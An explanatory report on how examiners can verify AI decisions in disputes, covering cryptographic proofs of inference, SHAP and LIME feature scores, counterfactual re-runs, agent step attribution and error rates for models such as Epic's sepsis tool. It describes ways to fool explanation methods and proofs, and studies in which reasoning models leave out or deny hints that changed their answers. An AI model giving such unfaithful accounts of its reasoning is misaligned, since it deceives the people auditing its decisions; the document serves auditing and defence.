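To keep the weights and the note secret, the supplier mixes random numbers into its commitments and messages. With some kinds of commitment, the examiner can also check sums of hidden numbers, because a sealed 3 and a sealed 4 combine into a valid seal for 7 without being opened. Cryptographers prove this secrecy by showing that someone who knew nothing about the weights, but could choose the random challenges in advance, could produce messages that look just like the real ones. The real messages therefore reveal nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

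### What a proof costs to make

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but making one takes far more computing than running the model. The table gives speeds reported by developers using different hardware and settings, so the rows show the general direction and are not a ranking.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One NVIDIA A100 chip | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
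| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Server without AI chips | 21.8 seconds per run |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Server without AI chips | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One NVIDIA H100 chip | 53 tokens a second |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One NVIDIA H100 chip | 110 tokens a second |

FlashProve, Anthropic's open-source prototype, is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The speed in the table comes from *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). At that rate, a 2,000-token admission note would take about 18 seconds. FlashProve handles 43 times as many tokens a second as zkLLM did, but on a newer chip. Its model, Llama 4 Maverick, is about 30 times as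 large as zkLLM's, though it uses only part of its network for each token. Proving still costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

In August, the start-up Attestable reported similar speeds, with proofs of 4 to 8 megabytes that took well under a second to check. A review of the launch by the technology company noze, *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, found that Attestable had not named its proof system or published a security analysis of it. An examiner would need both to judge how hard it would be to make a false proof.

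Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs need so much computing power. AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The supplier also has to account for every intermediate value in the network, and may run out of memory. In their tests, no single step dominated. When they ran zkLLM on 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the largest share of the time, at 36 per cent, but with 2,048 tokens it was recalculating the model in whole numbers, at 44 per cent.

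Promises to speed up these proofs quickly are hard to trust. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the time for one layer fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Of the 20 specialised hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been tried on a neural network, and all three were tried on older types of image-recognition network.

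Proving each layer of a model separately can shorten the wait, because several computers can work at once. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, which forces each layer to start from the previous layer's output. On an ordinary processor, proving one layer of a very small model, 128 numbers wide, took 94 seconds. Wang did not measure the time for the smallest GPT-2, which is 768 wide, but projects about 68 seconds a layer on an AI chip, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in turn. The complete proof would be about 83 kilobytes. This GPT-2 has only 124 million weights, a fiftieth as many as the example hospital's model.

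Wang intends NanoZK for medical, legal and regulatory decisions that can wait minutes for a proof. NanoZK can hide a patient's note from the examiner, but the supplier still reads it, as with any cloud service.

### A faster check with a weaker guarantee

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids most of the computation needed for a proof by checking only a small part of the model's calculation. The supplier runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The examiner then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, with one value in each layer. For each value on the path, the supplier reveals the numbers that fed into it and the weights that connect them. The examiner recalculates the value and checks the weights against a commitment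 that the developer published after training.

They compared this method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, using an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | zkLLM | Random paths |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's extra work | 388.3 seconds to prove | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus a fraction of a millisecond for the openings |
| Examiner's work | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
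| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |
| What it checks | Every step | The steps on the chosen paths |
| What it reveals | Nothing about the weights | Some weights and intermediate values |

The method works well against a supplier that swaps in a different model and reports that model's intermediate values honestly. Two models that give clearly different answers also have different intermediate values, usually in many places, so checking almost any path will expose the swap. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model and found measurable differences in every layer they tested. They also tried to forge intermediate values that would fit the genuine weights, and failed on all of about 3.5 million paths. This is good evidence that the method resists the forgeries they tried, but they acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

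The guarantee is much weaker against a supplier that falsifies one answer by hand. If the supplier alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The examiner would need about 12,300 paths to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the change, and the proof would grow accordingly. The method therefore suits a regulator who checks a supplier's work over thousands of requests, where repeated cheating would soon be detected. It suits a dispute over one death less well, because the supplier has a strong incentive to falsify just one score. The supplier also has to reveal some of its weights, so the method is of little use when the purpose of the proof was to keep them secret.

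### Proofs about training and testing

A supplier may also need to prove which data it trained a model on, for example to show that it left out patients who had refused consent. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for proving that a model was fine-tuned, or adjusted with new data, from a public starting model through a stated procedure, using only data from a committed list. Each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

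According to Xia and colleagues, Akgül and colleagues did not report the size of the model. Xia and colleagues tested a different system on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving one training step took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as running the step. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Training a large model from scratch takes far more steps, and nobody has come close to proving a full training run of that kind.

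*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier can prove its model's score on an auditor's test, which is a more modest proof and probably more useful to a regulator. The supplier commits to its finished model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot tune the model to them. The score could measure accuracy, or the gap in accuracy between two groups of patients. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving took 131 seconds, and for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights it took 41 to 59 seconds. These figures cover only the main operations, timed separately, so a complete proof would take longer.

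If the time grew in proportion, a test with 500 patients' notes would take at least 18 hours, which is acceptable for a yearly inspection. But the supplier sees the test texts, so the auditor would need permission to share the notes or have to remove identifying details. The proof also does not cover how the supplier trained the model.

### How a false statement could pass

The mathematics makes a false proof extremely unlikely, but the software can still contain mistakes. In the modified zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues used, a proof remained valid after the weights were changed, because the code did not tie the weights to the statement being proved, so the proof could not show which model ran. Before relying on a proof system, an examiner should test it with a wrong model, a wrong input and a wrong output, and confirm that it rejects all three.

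Rounding can cause subtler errors. Earlier systems that certify properties of a hidden model, such as its fairness, use methods that assume exact numbers, but their proof software rounds them. In *Azkaban*, Baluta (2026) found that a model could therefore receive a certificate without having the property. Azkaban calculates with ranges wide enough to allow for the rounding. It works for simpler networks of the kind a bank might use to score loans, and Baluta reports proving fairness up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system. It can also certify that a model resists small changes in its input, which Baluta believes no earlier zero-knowledge system could do.

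If the example hospital's live system uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, a proof about the model converted to whole numbers might give 0.3129 where the log has 0.3117. The hospital would then have to run the converted model on its wards, or the examiner would have to decide how large a difference to accept, as with a re-run.

Many proof systems, including zkLLM, DeepProve and NanoZK, also use commitments based on elliptic curves. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December extend to those curves, a supplier might be able to prove a false statement. Systems based on hashes avoid this risk. Xia and colleagues found that, for one block of a network, a hash-based proof was about seven times larger than a curve-based one but took a third less time to make.

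### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the calculation in its statement. If the hospital's software had cut off the end of the patient's note, the proof for the shortened text would still be valid. Secrecy makes the error harder to notice, because an examiner who cannot read the note will not see that it stops mid-sentence. The hospital could address this by cryptographically committing to the full note on admission and including the shortening step in the statement. Even then, the proof would not show whether the nurse who wrote the note had recorded the right blood pressure.

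A valid proof, like an exact re-run, can be produced for a bad model. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a dishonest supplier commits to a model with the advertised number of weights, but chooses them so that most of the calculation has no effect. The proofs still pass because the supplier did run the model it committed to.

A proof also does not reveal which cases the operator left out, so the examiner still needs an independent count of the cases. When a system produces written answers, the operator could generate 20 versions, keep the one it liked best and provide a proof for that one. To prevent this, the operator has to commit to the random seed before it sees any answer.

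### When a proof is worth its cost

A proof would add little for the example hospital, because anyone can download the model and a court can let an examiner read the note in confidence. The examiner can then check the hash of the weights and re-run the case in about a second. Even if the weights were secret, a protective order would often be enough, as it was for the TrueAllele source code in *Pickett*.

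When the two sides have their own experts and the experts' re-runs disagree, a referee can settle the dispute with less computation than a full proof requires. Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure in which both sides commit to their intermediate values, and the referee searches for the step where those values diverge. The referee compares the values at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. For a calculation of a billion steps, about 30 comparisons narrow the disagreement to a single step that the referee can check directly. This works as long as one of the two sides did the calculation correctly and both used exactly repeatable arithmetic.

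Proofs are most valuable when there is no examiner that both sides trust. A government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors copy its military software, and a supplier may refuse to send its weights to a foreign regulator. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Proofs also have an advantage over attestation, because physical access to a computer doesn't help anyone prove a false equation. Once a supplier has made a proof, thousands of customers can check it without hiring an expert.

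The computing that proofs require is a weaker objection than it first appears, because the supplier doesn't have to prove everything. Xia and colleagues suggest that providers commit to their calculations as they run them and make proofs only on demand or for a random sample. For a single disputed death, even half an hour of computing would cost far less than an expert witness. If a supplier proved 299 of every 200,000 outputs, and each proof took 95 times the normal computing, its total computing would increase by about 14 per cent, plus whatever the commitments required. Engineering is likely to be the greater expense, because the supplier would have to convert the model, check the proof software and do both again after each update.

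Where a trusted examiner can get access to the model, a re-run is still the better choice. It takes less computation, and the examiner can also restore a missing paragraph or delete one symptom from the note and see how the score changes. Testing each of those changes with a proof alone would require a new statement, a new proof and the supplier's cooperation.

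## Showing why a decision came out as it did

An operator can try to show why an AI system gave a particular output with feature scores, which divide the output among the parts of the input, or by presenting the reasoning that some models write before they answer. An examiner with access to the system can also change part of the input and run the system again to see how the output changes. The law entitles some people to reasons for a decision, but it seldom specifies how to check that the reasons are true.

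### Who can demand reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the operator of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems, which are listed in point 2 of the annex. If an AI system helped a grid company choose which streets to disconnect, the households there could not use Article 86 to find out why.

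The dead patient's family probably couldn't use Article 86 either. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, includes emergency-department systems that prioritise patients, but only if they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis. The example hospital's model assesses clinical risk, so it more likely counts as a medical device, which Article 86 does not cover.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) treats it as having applied since 2 August 2026. But the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so an operator could argue that none of these systems is legally high-risk before then. If Mahale is right, people can already demand explanations, but operators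 do not yet have to keep the logs that would support them.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives a more established right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused CK, an Austrian woman, a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

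The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

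An expert in the Austrian proceedings also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The Court did not include this in the right. A person can therefore get a clear explanation and still not be able to tell whether it is true. The GDPR also does not protect dead people's data, so the patient's family would need a right under national law.

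Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation, which would mainly be for decisions with real human involvement. New EU consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, give borrowers a further right. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), these rules cover any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

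### What American lenders must tell refused applicants

Regulation B requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Under the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quoted in NAFCU's *Common Compliance Violations*, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender whose model uses 500 pieces of information can therefore comply with four short phrases, as long as they accurately describe the reasons for the refusal.

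On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew two circulars on how this duty applies to AI, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The second circular, from 2023, had warned them against ticking the nearest reason on the official sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

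The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from Regulation B itself. The bureau amended the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* affects that duty. One change removes claims based only on a lending rule's unequal effects on different groups, so evidence of why a model refused someone is now more important to a borrower who alleges discrimination.

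From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Feature scores

Lenders often use feature scores to find the main reasons for their decisions. The best-known method, SHAP, adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members.

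Suppose a loan model gives the average applicant a 0.20 risk of default and gives one applicant 0.50. She has a low income and a recent missed payment. The software starts with the average applicant and adds her details in every combination:

| Details added | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Her income | 0.30 |
| Her missed payment | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.50 |

Her income raises the risk by 0.10 if the software adds it first, and by 0.25 if it adds the missed payment first. Her income's feature score is the average of the two, 0.175. The missed payment raises the risk by 0.05 if added first and by 0.20 if added second, so its score is 0.125. The two scores add up to 0.30, the whole difference between this applicant's risk and the average applicant's.

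Twenty details have more than a million combinations, so the software usually tests a sample. It leaves a detail out by replacing it with values from a background set of other applicants. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. Another common method, LIME, also creates altered copies of the case, then finds a simple weighted sum that roughly matches the model's outputs for them.

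Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited these artificial cases in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). In one test, they built a model that used a detector to tell real criminal defendants from artificial cases, then judged the real defendants by race alone and the artificial cases by an irrelevant feature. LIME relied mostly on artificial cases, so it ranked the irrelevant feature first. The trick worked less consistently against SHAP.

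Later work showed that an operator can mislead an examiner without changing the model. In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues carefully chose the background cases to reduce a sensitive feature's SHAP score by up to 90 per cent, and statistical checks did not detect the manipulation. An examiner can block this attack by choosing the background cases independently. Other researchers have built defences that include more realistic artificial cases and tests for models that treat artificial cases differently from real ones.

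Feature scores can mislead even when nobody has manipulated them. If a model uses postcode but not race, race may get a score of zero even where postcode is a close substitute for it. Feature scores also describe the model's output without showing whether it was correct. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that this is a mathematical limit of the most popular methods.

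### The model's own stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The example hospital's model does not, but a bank could save this text as its explanation for refusing a loan. The text can leave out things that influenced the result, even though it may look like a record of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers can measure these omissions by introducing an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek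 R1's in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Both models are now old, and results vary widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found that the share of reasoning texts acknowledging the hint ranged from about 40 to 90 per cent. Results also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same set of about 10,000 texts, the overall acknowledgement rate ranged from about 70 to 83 per cent. William Walden (2026) asked models directly about unusual content in the question, and they denied relying on hints that had changed their answers.

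Models can also write misleading reasons without a planted hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

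Some evidence also favours written reasoning. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that when a model could use a hint only by working through it in writing, the text almost always showed that work. A simple fact such as a postcode needs no such working, so it can affect a loan decision without appearing in the text. If a bank's model writes that an applicant's postcode is a concern, the examiner has good reason to investigate, but if the text does not mention the postcode, the examiner still has to change the postcode and run the application again.

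### Changing one thing and running the system again

A counterfactual test changes one part of an input and compares the new output with the original. At the example hospital, the examiner first confirms that the saved model and note still give a score of 0.31. The note contains the sentence "Long history of anxiety, has attended before with similar symptoms." When the examiner deletes only that sentence and runs the model again, the score rises to 0.46.

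Rounding cannot explain a change of 0.15 if scores for the same note vary by no more than about 0.003. But if the software cuts off long notes, deleting the sentence might have let in a few extra words from the end, which could have raised the score. The examiner should therefore replace the sentence with a neutral one of the same length, such as a remark about the patient's travel to hospital. Deleting each of the other sentences in turn, which takes about a minute for a note of 60 sentences, would show whether 0.15 is unusually large.

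If these checks give the same result, the test shows that the sentence lowered this patient's score enough to prevent an alert, because the score without it was 0.46, above the threshold of 0.40. The examiner can establish this without understanding the model's weights.

The test does not show that 0.46 was the more accurate score. Patients who repeatedly visit for anxiety may really be less likely to deteriorate, or the model may have learned to discount anxious patients' symptoms, as doctors sometimes do. Only the outcomes of many similar patients could show which is true. The test also does not show that the patient would have lived, because staff would have had to see the alert and act on it, and the treatment would have had to work in time.

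A test that finds no change is harder to interpret. If the note mentioned the patient's anxiety twice, deleting either mention alone might leave the score at 0.31, even though deleting both would raise it. The examiner should test likely combinations of deletions before concluding that a piece of information had no influence.

Counterfactuals also suit the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested. For example, a lender can tell an applicant that €300 more monthly income would have led to approval. But a smaller debt or a longer employment history might also have led to approval. The lender chooses which true explanation to give, and could leave out one that would reveal discrimination.

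### Finding the decisive step in an agent's work

When an AI agent takes several steps to reach a decision, changing an early step may change the later ones too. Mahale proposes a way to estimate how much each step contributed. The examiner resamples the agent's action at one step many times from the same model, lets the run continue each time, and compares the average outcome with the original.

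Mahale demonstrates the method on an artificial chain of four steps. Applied to a loan, it could work like this:

1. The agent chooses a layout for its notes, which has no effect on the outcome.
2. It retrieves a credit record, which is good (1) or bad (0).
3. It chooses a greeting, which also has no effect.
4. It makes a recommendation, which follows the record nine times in ten and otherwise reverses it.

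The first three steps are random, like coin tosses. The outcome is the average of the record and the recommendation. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

| Step redrawn | Effect with new random numbers later | Effect with the original random numbers later | Effect with later actions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit record | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Greeting | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
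| Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps use new random numbers, redrawing the layout also repeats the coin toss for the credit record, so the average outcome falls to 0.5 and the layout appears as important as the record. If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the record stays the same and the layout's effect is zero. The last column shows a step's direct effect, measured by keeping the later actions exactly as they were. For the credit record this is −0.25, which is half of its total effect. The other half came through the recommendation.

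Even with shared random numbers, a total effect of zero can be misleading. In about one run in ten, the recommendation reverses the record. The replay of such a run reverses every record it draws, so a good record always comes with a bad recommendation and vice versa. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the record's total effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25.

Sharing random numbers between two runs is harder when a language model chooses the actions, because a change in one step alters the probabilities of the words that follow. In one simulation with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, the usual way of turning a random number into a token chose the same token in both runs 41 per cent of the time. A method that uses both runs' probabilities did so 82 per cent of the time. Mahale found that, with larger vocabularies but the same overall difference in probabilities,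 the usual method could fall below 1 per cent while the second method stayed at 82 per cent.

The method works only if the operator has saved what an ordinary re-run needs, for every step of the original run. The operator must also have logged:

- the order and type of every step, and which earlier output it used;
- the key that generated each random number, which must depend only on the run, the step and the repetition;
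- the probabilities from which the model chose its words, or a sufficient summary of them;
- when each tool read outside data, and whether repeating its action would be safe;
- the fixed rule that turned the agent's work into a decision, which must not itself use a model.

Engineers can record the random keys with almost no overhead if they plan for it, but nobody can add the keys afterwards. The probabilities take the most storage. At two bytes for each of 100,000 possible tokens, a 1,000-token answer would need 200 megabytes. An operator could leave the probabilities out, but the estimates would be less precise.

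The AI Act sets no such list for credit decisions. Its minimum period for keeping logs is six months, whereas suppliers must keep technical documentation for ten years. If several companies run parts of an agent, Mahale recommends that they all record a shared identifier so that an examiner can reconstruct the run.

Mahale checked the calculations on artificial chains and word probabilities, not on a language model or a working business system. A planned experiment would compare the steps that ordinary monitoring tools highlight with those that caused a decision. The plan is public, but no suitable live system was available to run it on. The method changes one step at a time, so it can miss steps that matter only in combination. No supplier has yet tried to meet the logging requirements.

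### How an opposing expert would challenge the evidence

An expert challenging feature scores would recalculate them with different background cases, or use LIME instead of SHAP. If low income dropped from first to fifth, the lender's stated reason would seem to come from its software settings. The expert would also ask for the complete list of scores, in case the lender had left an embarrassing factor off the refusal notice.

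With written reasoning, the expert would first ask whether the bank had saved the original text, because some suppliers provide only a summary. The expert could then run the same application several times with different random seeds. If the model refused the loan each time but gave different reasons, the saved explanation would be much less convincing. The expert could also remove the stated reason, the missed payment, from the application. If the model still refused the loan, the missed payment was not essential to the refusal, though it might have been one of several sufficient reasons.

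The hospital's expert would ask how many edits the family's expert had tried before finding one that raised the score above 0.40. If there were hundreds, some might have raised it for reasons that have little to do with the patient's illness. The hospital's expert might also produce other notes in which the same sentence barely changed the score, or argue that the note without the sentence described a different patient. The family's expert would be in a stronger position if they had committed to a list of edits before the test and disclosed every result. In a US federal court, this would also help show that the method was reliable, as Rule 702 requires.

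When the decision was made by an agent, the two sides' experts could blame different steps without either making a mistake. Mahale compared the new method with an earlier rule by Jaineet Shah, which identifies the last step that still affected the outcome. In 60 runs of the artificial chain, Shah's rule always identified the recommendation, while the new method identified the credit record 52 times. Experts should therefore state whether they are looking for the step that made the difference or the point at which the outcome became fixed.

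The opposing expert should also ask how often redrawing a step produced a different action. If an agent always makes the same choice at a step, every replay will repeat that choice, and its measured effect will be zero however important it was.

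## Measuring how the system and its human reviewers behave over many cases

An examiner needs outcomes for many similar patients to find out whether the dead patient's score of 0.31 was too low. If the model is sound, about 31 per cent of those patients should deteriorate. Human review also has to be measured over many cases, because one doctor's approval of one score is little evidence of whether doctors normally read what they approve.

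### An error rate for the example hospital

The examiner first decides which patients to count. To check whether scores like the dead patient's are too low, the examiner could take everyone who scored between 0.29 and 0.33 during the year, say 3,000 people. The list should include patients who later moved to another hospital, since some of them moved because they got worse.

The examiner then draws 200 of these patients at random. Two doctors who have not seen the scores separately read each patient's later records and judge whether the patient deteriorated, using a definition the examiner fixed beforehand. The definition should not depend on what the staff did, because if "deteriorated" meant "received emergency treatment", a patient whose decline nobody noticed would count as not having deteriorated.

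Suppose 118 of the 200 deteriorated, which is 59 per cent. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, so the examiner also reports a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a share p in a sample of n patients, the usual formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here it gives a range of about 52 to 66 per cent. The expected 31 per cent is far below that range, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and the hospital's scores around 0.31 are much too low. This would not prove that the dead patient's own risk was 59 per cent, because the 200 patients differ in ways the score does not capture.

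The examiner should repeat the calculation for separate groups, including patients with a history of anxiety. If the sample contained only 12 of them and 9 deteriorated, the interval would run from about 47 to 91 per cent. (The formula above is unreliable for such small numbers, so this interval and the later ones use a refinement by the statistician Edwin Wilson.) To narrow the interval, the examiner would have to sample more patients from that group. If 150 of 200 deteriorated, it would run from about 69 to 80 per cent.

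### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

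*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports a University of Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, it missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. But it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model identified just 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

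Much of the disagreement came from how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but called its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when clinicians acted on it, so the model could get credit for cases that doctors had already found. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But the model would also miss more cases at a higher threshold.

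Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms.

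These figures leave out some important patients. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. Counting those cases as misses would lower the share caught there from 60 to about 42 per cent. The test also counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected would count as not having sepsis.

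An alert can also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which can make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert appear correct. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the new version for more than five months without showing staff the scores. They then applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits.

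| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of patients mattered even more. In about 68 per cent of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

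The results by group also show how a narrow interval can mislead. Of 1,397 maternity admissions, only one met the Adult Sepsis Event definition. Dutta and colleagues list an AUC of 0.04 for this group, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05, but these figures depend entirely on that one patient. There was also only one case under Sepsis-3, but the AUC was 0.80. An examiner should therefore ask for the number of cases behind every interval.

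Evaluators can also count either patients or predictions. The new version scores each patient every 15 minutes, so it has many chances to flag someone during a long stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the AUC was 0.86 counting each patient once but 0.62 counting every prediction. A nurse deciding whether to act on a particular alert needs the prediction-level figure.

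### The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time

Appeals supply decisions that somebody has checked, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much nursing care someone will need, allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company knows the tool has a "90% error rate". They base this on their claim that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed on internal appeal or before an administrative law judge. They allege this "upon information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

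The patients also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a study in which KFF, a health-policy research group, examined plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces in 2021. Those plans are separate from Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the lawsuit.

Suppose both percentages did apply to nH Predict. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800. If all of those were correct, the error rate would be:

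180 / 100,000 = 0.18%

If all of them were wrong, it would be:

(180 + 99,800) / 100,000 = 99.98%

The appeals alone cannot show where in that range the true rate lies. Patients may appeal mostly when they have a strong case, which would make 90 per cent too high for denials in general. But the sickest patients may have strong cases and be too ill to appeal. Even with more appeals, the range could stay wide. KFF reported that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 10 per cent of refused requests for advance approval in 2022 and won about 83 per cent of those appeals. At those rates, the error rate could be anywhere from 8.3 to 98.3 per cent.

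Even these ranges hold only if every appeal reached the right answer. The patients allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches a judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company did not contest the appeal. The 90 per cent figure, as worded, also leaves out appeals to the independent review organisations that handle an earlier stage, where at least three of the named plaintiffs lost. A wrong refusal is not necessarily the tool's mistake, so measuring nH Predict's error rate would require comparing the length of stay it predicted with the length each patient needed.

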